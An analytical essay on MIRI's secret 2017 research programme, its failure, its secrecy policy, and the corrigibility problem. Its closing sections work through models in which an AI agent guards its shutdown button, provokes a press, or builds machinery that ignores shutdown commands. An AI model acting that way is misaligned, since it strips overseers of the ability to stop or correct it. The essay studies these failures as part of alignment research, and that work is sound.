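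MIRI told recruits that the work offered clear feedback, because they could see whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had a proof. This is an advantage over purely philosophical research. But a type checker can confirm only that a program fits the researchers' definition of limited optimisation, not that the definition captures what would make a powerful AI safe.

The method also changed whom MIRI could hire. Previously, MIRI knew how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician who closely shared its taste in problems. It now believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could do the work, and that they would need less of that shared taste because the new research seemed to "give out its own guideposts". MIRI wanted people at the level of a very good Google programmer and did not require a doctorate or a background in machine learning.

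The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, whose arrival MIRI (2018) announced in November 2018. Kmett had popularised "lenses", which let Haskell programmers refer to part of a data structure, say what to do with it, and combine such references. He also maintained many of Haskell's central libraries, including one for automatic differentiation, the technique that machine-learning programs use to calculate gradients.

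But Kmett did not spend most of his time on the private research. After about sixteen months, he wrote that he worked "around the edges", looking for obstacles in neighbouring research that he could remove for MIRI. Some of what he wanted to do needed too much outside feedback to be done in private. He sometimes helped with a private project close to his experience, and sometimes suggested a new way to frame a problem or introduced colleagues to people he knew. MIRI said that his advice gave its engineering projects some practical grounding.

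In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), an online question session, Buck Shlegeris said he split his time about equally between recruitment and technical work. Most of the technical work was private, and he described it only as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs.

In late 2018 he had expected MIRI to hire about ten engineers over the following year, but it hired about five. He had come to think MIRI needed to be choosier, because slightly better engineers produced much more. The unusual Haskell abstractions helped programmers who understood them but slowed down the rest. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on. He thought that with more managers, MIRI could plausibly have used good engineers it was turning away. The work was therefore harder to expand than the 2018 announcement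 had suggested, partly because of MIRI's choice of tools and the way it organised its staff.

### What MIRI spent, and how many people it hired

At the end of 2017, MIRI set a goal of growing "big and fast", and its budget more than tripled over the next three years. The totals below cover the whole organisation.

| Year | Total spending | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | MIRI sets a target of about ten hires in two years |
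| 2018 | $3.75 million | Three join |
| 2019 | About $6 million | The team has eight more people than two years earlier |
| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | A ninth addition brings the team to 20 in February |

MIRI spent a little over $19 million in these four years. That total also covers the Agent Foundations work, a new office and workshops for computer scientists, so it does not show how much went to the 2017 programme, MIRI's largest focus. MIRI spent about $300,000 in 2018 on securing and fitting out the office and about $170,000 on nine research interns. In 2020 it spent more than expected because it relocated staff and took precautions in response to the pandemic.

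The figure of 20 researchers also overstates the size of the programme. It includes the mathematicians working on agent foundations, as well as Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019. Hubinger planned to work on a different approach to alignment and published much of his work.

A shortage of money or people is a poor explanation for what happened next. MIRI came close to its hiring target, although it found fewer engineers than Shlegeris had hoped. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It held no winter fundraiser that year because it already had strong support and wanted to settle its plans before asking for more.

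### Three years of progress reports

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new research "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations. It also said the work was going much more slowly than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software, and that it remained eager to hire more people to speed it up.

In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt a little less confused every week. Typically, he and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours, realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and then understand it better. His example was discovering that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Order theory is the mathematics of relations such as "is contained in", under which some pairs of things cannot be ranked.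 Discoveries like this let the researchers merge separate frameworks into simpler ones.

Soares hoped that enough of this work would give MIRI a platform for exciting results on the central obstacles to alignment, which he expected "reasonably soon". He had expected such results earlier and was disappointed to have spent so much time repairing his own frameworks instead. MIRI said that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. It still planned to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021.

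Soares's sense of growing clarity was weak evidence that the programme would succeed. Merging three problems into one can be real progress, as it often has been in mathematics, but a researcher can also feel growing clarity while building a neat framework that never solves the original problem. Soares's forecast of exciting results soon was a better test, because it could be proved wrong within a short time.

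In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported limited progress that year on the research its leaders had been most excited about. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as the focus of their main efforts. MIRI's newsletter that month said more mildly that the work had made less concrete progress than expected and was being scaled back. Both were judgements about the programme's prospects. MIRI did not say that a decisive experiment had gone wrong or that anyone had proved the approach impossible.

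MIRI partly credited its living arrangements for the change of direction. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in fairly rural areas, and they found that research moved faster. They got feedback sooner and ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most for their plans, so they changed course more often. Leaving the 2017 programme was the biggest of these changes. If MIRI was right, its earlier way of working probably delayed its discovery that the programme was in trouble.

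### Three possible causes and a deadline

Soares named three possible reasons for the failure and said he did not know which was correct. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be inherently very hard, or the theory underlying the project might be flawed. If the execution was at fault, a better-run team could succeed in a second attempt. A more patient team might succeed if the problem was just very hard, but neither change would help if the theory was wrong.

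The public evidence does not settle the question. The software delays of 2018 and Shlegeris's remarks about hiring and management suggest some problems with execution. The time Soares spent on his frameworks in 2019 fits all three explanations, since people rebuild their concepts when they have made mistakes, when a subject is hard, and when the original idea was wrong. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought someone might rescue the projects, for instance by correcting errors in how MIRI had approached them. That suggests he did not think flawed theory was the only likely cause, but his hope is hard to assess without seeing the work.

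MIRI stopped the programme partly because Soares felt that the work was moving too slowly, given how hard alignment seemed and how soon AGI might arrive. He argued that MIRI should therefore give up on it and look for projects with a real chance of influencing how developers build the first AGI systems. One can accept this argument without losing confidence in the theory. Suppose the theory has a 50% chance of being right and, if it is right, MIRI has a 40% chance of finishing in time. The programme then has a 20% chance of helping. If slow progress cuts the chance of finishing in time to 4%, the programme's chance of helping falls to 2%, even though the theory is still 50% likely to be right.

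MIRI had already shortened its timelines by 2017, and in 2018 it described haste as essential. It had also recognised that if deep learning was already close to AGI, its research would help mainly by applying directly to deep-learning systems. A programme that aimed to replace gradient descent was poorly suited to that, so it depended more than most alignment research on AGI being some way off. In 2020 Soares said that the team was too slow for the time it thought it had, but he did not say that timelines had shortened again.

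A weak point in this reasoning is that MIRI had nothing better to move to. Its research leaders were still pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and some of them still had hope in the research they were giving up. Abandoning it to search for a new plan makes sense if the search has a fair chance of success, but MIRI gave no estimate of that chance.

Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI did not rule out using some of the programme's theories and insights in its later plans. Kmett later became head of software at Groq and then founded Positron AI, another AI hardware company. Shlegeris became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It is not clear whether the end of the programme prompted either move.

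### What the failure covers

Readers disagreed about how much MIRI had admitted. In one online discussion, a commenter said MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that it was scaling back the research directions it had begun in 2017, but not its agent foundations projects. He used the term to mean work that came from the 2014 agenda or dealt with the puzzles of embedded agency. The commenter had meant any research that seeks a basic understanding of agency, and in that broader sense MIRI was leaving the approach it had thought most promising.

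Other statements from the time support Bensinger. MIRI said it had run many other research programmes alongside the 2017 one. It named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020, Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism". The Cartesian frames theory describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

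MIRI continued to support agent foundations, but its leaders did not make it their main effort again after losing confidence in their favourite project. Another reader noticed that MIRI was talking about committing to an entirely new approach, which did not sound like a return to its research from before 2017.

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, potential donors asked about MIRI's record, and an employee's reply distinguished more sharply between theory and engineering. Speaking personally, the employee said the Agent Foundations team had been a "slam dunk" at the time because it produced a lot of good research. The employee thought a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates overlap only partly with the 2017 programme, so the employee may have meant one of the projects that followed it.

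The two lines of research were still closely related. In 2018 MIRI had said that the new directions tackled "the same sort of problem" from new angles, and called them "quite contiguous" with research in the style of Agent Foundations. Soares made the same point when he warned recruits who were unmoved by logical inductors. There was also at least one concrete connection. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the 2014 agenda's puzzle about trusting a successor.

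Because of these links, the programme's failure also counts somewhat against the theory. Soares and Yudkowsky had helped to choose both lines of research, and Soares judged both by whether they left him less confused. During the 2017 programme he felt he was becoming less confused, but the results he predicted did not follow. Outsiders therefore have less reason to trust the same feeling when he cites it as evidence that logical induction brought alignment closer. They can check the theorems themselves, but the theorems do not show that alignment is any closer.

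The programme also partly tested whether MIRI's way of thinking could help anyone build an AI system. In 2017, Daniel Dewey doubted that the theory would apply to advanced AI. People who knew the theory as well as anyone then spent more than three years trying to develop practical new foundations for AI with the same general outlook, but failed. This fits Dewey's doubts, although he was writing about a different line of research.

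The programme's failure does not show that agent foundations was unsound, because the programme also needed a general and workable alternative to gradient descent, which agent foundations researchers had never promised. Even if every idea in embedded agency was sound, a group of at most 20 people could easily fail to replace a method that the rest of the field had spent years and enormous sums improving. It is also unclear how much the programme used particular results such as logical induction. When Soares listed flawed theory as a possible cause, he meant the theory underlying the new project, which outsiders have not seen.

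The more likely the programme was to succeed if MIRI's kind of theory was sound, the more its failure should lower confidence in that theory. Suppose someone in 2018 gave the theory a 50% chance of being a sound guide to building alignable AI, and thought the programme could not succeed unless it was. If they thought the programme had a 10% chance of success given a sound theory, its failure should lower their confidence in the theory to about 47%. If they thought it had a 50% chance, their confidence should fall to about 33%. The failure should therefore have lowered confidence more among people who shared MIRI's optimism in 2018 than among those who had always thought the programme unlikely to succeed.

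## What did withholding results do to the research and to outside judgement of it?

Outsiders know little about the 2017 programme because MIRI kept its results private. In 2017 MIRI planned to keep its new exploratory work private until at least late that year, and then to consider making some projects public. It also acknowledged that writing up results is often worth the researchers' time. By late 2018 it had adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

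Nate Soares said he was describing how he saw the decision, not making an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position. But he gave his reasons at length, and some are stronger than others.

### The case for closed rooms

MIRI withheld results partly to save time. It wanted to finish the research before anyone built AGI, and it expected to do much of the work in sequence, because researchers could approach some confusions only after resolving others. Many other people were already trying to interest the wider field in AI safety, so MIRI chose to spend its time on research rather than exposition or persuasion.

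Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood what the research was for. He knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could report being a little less confused about something. A few outsiders shared MIRI's questions, and he accepted that losing their collaboration was a real drawback.

MIRI also believed its researchers thought better in private. An idea about alignment might help someone build more powerful AI five or ten years later, and researchers tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not had time to consider. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. These reports are some evidence that worry was holding people back, but much weaker evidence that the freer thinking produced better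 results.

Readers who discussed the announcement in *On MIRI's new research directions* found this argument persuasive. One recognised the problem from biosecurity, where experts avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks because they might give someone the idea. Another quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone with teaching him to trust his own judgement. That reader thought the policy was a very bad way to build a research field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own progress.

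### Would better theory speed up AI?

The remaining reason for withholding results was that a theory meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful. MIRI used two pieces of mathematics to show how much this effect could vary.

MIRI would want to spread its insights as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors. An ordinary square-root program takes one number and returns one number, which may be slightly off. The interval version takes a lower and an upper bound, such as 3.9 and 4.1, and returns bounds on the square root, in this case 1.974 and 2.025. The method doesn't make calculations faster, and people use it only to be sure that an error is no larger than they assume. Its discoverer could therefore publish it without any risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends.

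Researchers relied on probability and statistics when they developed machine learning, a use that the mathematicians who worked out probability theory centuries earlier could not have foreseen. Researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms, although the theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it.

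MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would have, so it favoured caution and possibly very long delays in publishing. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the group had earlier "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Machine-learning researchers were still not using logical induction in 2018, two years after its release, but that was too soon to tell what people might build on it within ten years.

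These reasons partly conflict. Haste matters most if AGI is close, but MIRI pointed out that if deep learning is already on the brink of AGI, a new theory has little time to make AI more powerful, so there is less need to hide it. MIRI answered that its staff disagreed about timelines and that it did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Ideas too raw to help a sympathetic colleague are probably also too raw to help a company build AGI. Their rawness is a reason to wait until they mature and then decide whether to publish, as MIRI said it would, but a weaker reason to keep withholding work that MIRI has given up.

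### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five costs of its policy:

- It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from its insights as they emerged.
- Visitors and distant colleagues could give it less feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and practical overhead.

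MIRI planned to offset part of the harm that withholding results would do to recruitment, and it was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. It expected to bear the other drawbacks in full, but still predicted that the policy would speed up its own research significantly. Two years later it scaled back the 2017 programme, partly because the work was too slow. Nobody can say how fast the work would have gone in the open, but even if withholding results sped it up, it was still too slow.

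Recruitment held up fairly well at first. MIRI came close to its hiring target by early 2020, and its workshops for computer scientists gave staff another way to judge candidates. Hiring then stopped, apparently because of the pandemic. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, an applicant for an engineering post says MIRI promised to get in touch when it could hire again but never did.

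A slower effect on recruitment would not show up in those years. One reader of the 2018 announcement pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years learn the subject from what it publishes, and would read even rough notes. Later recruits had to rely more on their opinion of the people involved. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa (2023) recalls that he joined in 2022 after another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, impressed him, and that he hoped Hebbar's collaboration with Soares would produce something exceptional.

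MIRI may have worried too little about how withholding results would affect other researchers. It conceded that the longer it waited to release a finding, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to repeat the work. One reader, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, feared repeating MIRI's work. Another thought separate efforts could be useful, and described a NASA practice in which three teams independently write the same software and the finished systems decide by majority vote, since all three are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. But that method depends on NASA having all three programs, and outside researchers could not compare their work with results MIRI withheld.

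### A solution without a paper

One result that outsiders never received concerns when an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does, a problem from MIRI's public agenda. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Each new agent can approve another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

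Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. It does not know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have proved each of its actions safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs the general principle that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

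Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, prevents a consistent proof system from proving that every statement it proves is true. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when it can already prove X. If T could prove this for every X, it would prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and therefore that 0 = 1.

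Adding stronger assumptions for each extra layer, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's work, avoids this problem only for a fixed number of generations. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes another option, in which the successor is allowed to think but not act. This makes the question of trust easier. For a self-modifying machine, it could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

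In 2018, Soares reported that he had solved the original version of this problem. He added in a footnote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and that he was not putting much time into papers. No such paper seems to have appeared by late 2026. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, includes two by Soares, but both predate the announcement by several years.

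Without the paper, outsiders cannot tell what Soares solved. Löb's theorem is correct, so a solution must change something, such as the logic, what the agent has to prove or what counts as trust. In 2017 MIRI said that most of its progress on trusting a successor had come from methods based on probability and fixed points rather than proof, but Soares did not say whether his solution used them. It may have been a major advance, or a trick that works only in the simplified original problem. He may also have found a mistake in it later.

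Other people kept working on the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), which cites the 2013 paper, proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. After leaving MIRI, Abram Demski used *Seeking Collaborators* to look for colleagues to work on tiling. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) includes a request for references to earlier work. Even a narrow solution would have given these researchers something to build on or rule out.

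This result seems to have stayed private because Soares had decided that exposition mattered less than new research. He intended to publish it, so he presumably thought it was safe. The same priorities that protected risky ideas therefore also kept other researchers from seeing a result that MIRI had given no reason to hide.

### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI's case for withholding results assumed that researchers could share ideas freely inside the organisation and worry later about releasing them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described something more restrictive in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected group that taught reasoning techniques.) She wrote that after MIRI's leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner, many of her colleagues worked on secret projects about which she learned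 almost nothing.

Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, since an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor was also discouraged from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because serious public discussion of the question might make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts.

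Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them but had misunderstood him on some points. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not dispute her description of the secrecy rules. Much of Taylor's post is about a mental health crisis in 2017. Commenters disputed its cause, and she answered them in *Occupational Infohazards*, but that dispute has little bearing on how MIRI handled its research.

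Commenters also disagreed about the rules. One thought that people MIRI trusted to work on alignment should be able to talk to each other without a manager's permission. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies tell people only what they need for their own jobs, to limit the damage from inevitable lapses. That practice suits work that managers can divide into separate parts, but it's a bad fit for deconfusion because nobody knows beforehand which ideas are connected. Soares's example of progress in 2019 was the discovery that three apparently unrelated problems needed the same mathematics.

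Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, so she saw only its beginnings. Kwa describes a later project, in 2022 and 2023, in which a small team, loosely mentored by Soares, looked for basic insights into how an idealised mind pursues goals. Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. The team understood that it needed his approval to pass on what he did share. Before discussing an idea of their own with outsiders, members had to work out how much of it came from Soares, which put them off sharing anything.

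In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, someone from the team roughly estimated the risk that Soares's way of thinking would spread and help people build more powerful AI. They put the chance that it would be useful to those people at 15%. If it was, the chance of its reaching them might be 15% if the team talked to others carefully and 50% if it talked to many people, making the overall risk about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier, the same person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which gives about 7% to 22.5%. If the team was unlikely to succeed, a risk of this size could make the whole project harmful on balance.

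The caution was not absurd, but the team seems to have followed a stricter rule than Soares intended. He said in the same discussion that under his agreement with Hebbar, members owed confidentiality to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to Soares, and that the rest of the team may not have understood this. Another commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

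The project also went without useful criticism until near the end, when the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had left MIRI some years before. Kwa wrote that Shlegeris pointed out enough problems to justify leaving the project sooner, had the team heard them earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' for easy discoveries to be likely. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares, so secrecy was only part of the trouble. Nobody has published a comparable account of daily work on the 2017 programme, which may have gone differently.

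### What donors could judge

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI after the announcement, but smaller donors lost their main way of telling whether the research was any good.

One donor published a yearly review of AI safety organisations that compared their papers with their budgets. For 2018, the donor found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" beyond a few pieces, while it expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. MIRI might have been protecting dangerous discoveries, but it might also have failed to produce anything publishable, enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or hidden misconduct. The donor did not accuse MIRI of any of the last three, but could not rule them out. Donors who funded secretive groups on trust would attract charlatans, but refusing to fund such groups would tempt honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money.

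The reviewer suggested that a few large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. A favourable outside review of logical induction had mattered a great deal for MIRI's 2017 grant, but nobody outside MIRI could review the 2017 programme, favourably or unfavourably.

The problem came up again in an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, when a potential donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. The donor suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report their general type, how many hours they took and whether they were still running.

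A MIRI employee replied that people slightly overrated secrecy as the reason MIRI did not publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up AI, but it did not publish the lists because it wanted to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. The employee said donors who wanted to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less. The potential donor answered that other charities change their projects often and still answer such questions.

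It is plausible that MIRI reports little mainly because it values flexibility. If so, donors should not take its silence as a sign that it has found something too dangerous to share. The employee also said that MIRI seems well calibrated about its projects, meaning that those it gives a 20% chance of success succeed about a fifth of the time. Outsiders cannot check this because MIRI stopped publishing research forecasts after 2018. Its earlier forecasts had a mixed record.

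### Which idea failed?

MIRI scaled back its 2017 programme in 2020 and, as of late 2026, does not appear to have released the technical work from it. It may never do so. The charity reviewer knew of a piece of work from 2010 that MIRI had withheld for similar reasons, and suspected that everyone had since forgotten it.

The case for withholding research is weaker if the research failed. Kwa reasoned that the later team's ideas were probably not very dangerous because the team was stuck, and suggested that researchers could work in public until they get impressive results. Similarly, an alternative to gradient descent that does not work is unlikely to speed up AI. Soares could answer that a failed project may still contain a dangerous idea. He thinks he may have ideas that could speed up AI, although he also says most ideas don't work. Some of his colleagues had also hoped to rescue parts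 of the programme. These are reasons to withhold particular details, but MIRI could still describe in general terms what it tried to build and where it got stuck.

Even a general description would help to separate the three causes that Soares thought possible. If the team had a clear design but never managed to build it, poor execution would look more likely. If the software worked only on tiny examples, the problem might just be very hard. If the team found that its definition of limited optimisation always left a loophole, a flaw in the underlying theory would look more likely.

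Outsiders know only that the people who chose the programme lost hope in it. They have not seen how it failed, so they cannot tell which idea failed or whether embedded agency depends on the same idea. The programme's defenders also cannot use private successes to support their case.

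## What did MIRI's pessimistic posts of 2021 and 2022 concede about its own theory?

Between November 2021 and December 2022, MIRI's leaders wrote at length about why they expected alignment to fail, but MIRI did not explain in public what had gone wrong inside the 2017 programme. Most of this writing argues generally that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and only a few passages assess MIRI's own research. Readers can easily mistake complaints about other researchers, or about how soon AGI will arrive, for admissions that the theory was wrong. The clearest admission concerns how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. MIRI had published its work on that problem, so outsiders can check the mathematics.

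### Chat logs without a plan

In late 2021 MIRI began publishing chatroom logs that it called "deliberately highly unedited and raw". According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an online collection of the logs, Eliezer Yudkowsky debated people including Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. They argued about how hard alignment is, how suddenly AI will improve, and why a system's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. The value of MIRI's theorems was not the main subject.

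In a discussion published that November, someone asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He said his first answer was "I don't know". He saw no way out through hard work alone. He had a few ideas he might try in machine learning, but they needed a large, closed project full of trustworthy people, and he did not know how to set one up. He did not propose going back to agent foundations.

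Yudkowsky was harsher about the field. He thought people liked projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He thought Christiano's basic ideas were all wrong, but praised him as one of the few people trying to have any, and said ten more like him might get something right. So Yudkowsky still wanted foundational research, but he no longer knew of any he expected to work.

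### An April Fools' post that was mostly serious

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and suggested that people try to help it fail with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the odds of survival, the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it does not. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, whether it raises the chance from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to about 67%. Someone using this measure can value a small improvement without pretending that it makes survival likely.

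He wrote that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". He added that somebody needed to make the attempt, because nobody could have been sure before MIRI tried that the problems would be too hard. He expected that neither Christiano's proposals nor Chris Olah's work on reading the insides of neural networks would be ready before DeepMind or another company built something fatal.

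The date and the title confused many readers. An imagined questioner asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but then hints that this is only a comforting way out. Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to clear up the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed. He wrote that only the title and that one answer were jokes. He added that thinking doom is likely is not a strategy, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk or told its staff to think in terms of dignity.

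Bensinger also denied that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. Five of them had answered his survey about a year earlier and estimated the chance of a very bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He warned that five people might not represent the whole team.

He also mentioned an older figure that is more relevant to the theory. In 2014, the year Soares helped write the Agent Foundations agenda, a newspaper reported that he saw only a 5% chance of adequate safeguards for advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation between important people in AI impressed him, and fell again when the politics got worse and he thought less of those people. MIRI's leaders were already gloomy when they still had high hopes for the theory, so their gloom in 2022 is not in itself a sign that they had stopped believing in it.

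Some readers who accepted the bleak forecast still disliked the advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrows its title from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win the hand. It agrees, for the sake of argument, that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but criticises Yudkowsky's way of putting it as depressing and demotivating. The disagreement was about morale and had no bearing on MIRI's research.

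### The lethalities, and the turn they lead to

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 numbered reasons to expect disaster. He first says that alignment is possible in principle. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

The textbook would contain simple ideas that work reliably. Yudkowsky compares them to an improvement in neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a complicated function called a sigmoid, until researchers found that replacing every negative number with zero worked much better. He expected people to have only the equivalent of sigmoids when they first had to align a system powerful enough to kill them, and to get no second try. His claim is about time and the number of attempts, so it leaves room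 for a correct theory that nobody has found yet.

Yudkowsky also argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why training can find it, and that alignment has no such core. This looks less favourable to theory, and a few years earlier he had expected the techniques in a safe AI to have very simple cores. The two views are compatible if he meant that training will not find alignment by itself, as his remarks about the textbook suggest.

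Soares developed the argument in two posts that summer. *A central AI alignment problem* used "sharp left turn" for the point when a system's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but its alignment does not. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he asked how other researchers' plans would deal with this. He thought most of them left out difficulties of this kind, which he called the "hard bits".

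Both men relied on human evolution, the example that *Embedded Agency* uses for subsystem alignment, and pointed out that people invented contraception once they became capable enough. MIRI's pessimism about modern AI therefore drew on its theory, and its leaders could not have rejected the theory without giving up part of their case for doom.

The posts do concede that MIRI had no solution to these difficulties. *AGI Ruin* says that the field was not making real progress and that nobody had a plan without obvious holes, and Yudkowsky made no exception for MIRI.

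### The search for an agent that allows shutdown

In the 23rd item, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", which is reasoning that chooses actions by their results. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch coffee once switched off, and almost any other goal would give it the same reason. He reports that MIRI looked for but did not find a "coherent formula" for an agent that accepts shutdown without trying to bring it about.

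This was a failure of agent foundations, not of the 2017 programme. "Error-tolerant agent designs" was one of the main technical parts of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, and MIRI had rated its progress there low from the start. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) contains the mathematics.

Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent always tries to maximize the expected score from a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The function for its normal work, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, and they want a button because U_N may contain mistakes. Another function, U_S, gives a high score for shutting down safely.

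Soares and colleagues wanted to combine these into a single function U. An agent with this function should shut down when its button is pressed, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can guard the button, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm the programmers, which raises it to 90%. Doing either lowers the value of its normal work to 9 points. The table shows the agent's expected score.

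| Points for shutting down | Do neither | Guard the button | Provoke a press | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 | Guard |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provoke |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Neither |
| 2, plus a correction | 10 | 9 | 9 | Neither |

In the top row, an agent that leaves the button alone expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points, and one that guards it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent would rather have the programmers press the button, and it may do something harmful to make them press it.

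Setting the reward at exactly 10 removes both temptations only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of its work to 1,000 points, it expects 505 points for leaving the button alone and about 900 for guarding it.

### The indifference correction, and how it fails

The correction in the last row of the table comes from an idea of Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. An intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless something made it indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues gave their agent this indifference by adding an adjustment f to its score after a press. For each first action a,

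f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E stands for the expected score. The adjustment pays the agent what it would have expected from working on, and takes away what it expects to get for shutting down. In the example, an agent that leaves the button alone would get 10 points for working and 2 for shutting down, so the adjustment is 8 and the agent gets 10 either way. If it guards the button, its work is worth only 9, and the adjustment falls to 7. It has given up a point and gained nothing. After a lottery win the adjustment rises to 998, so the agent still does not mind a press.

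The agent also shuts down when it should. The adjustment depends only on the agent's first action, so once the button is pressed the agent can't increase the adjustment, and it scores highest by following U_S. This was real progress, because the formula meets one requirement completely and removes the agent's simplest reasons to guard or press the button.

But Soares and colleagues also proved that the corrected agent chooses its first action exactly as if nobody would ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. It can write a version that ignores shutdown commands, which allows work worth 10 points, or one that obeys them, which allows work worth 9.99. If the machinery kept running after a press, U_S would give a score of −1,000. The agent still chooses the version that ignores shutdown commands, for the extra 0.01 points, because the adjustment rises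 to 1,010 and fully offsets the loss.

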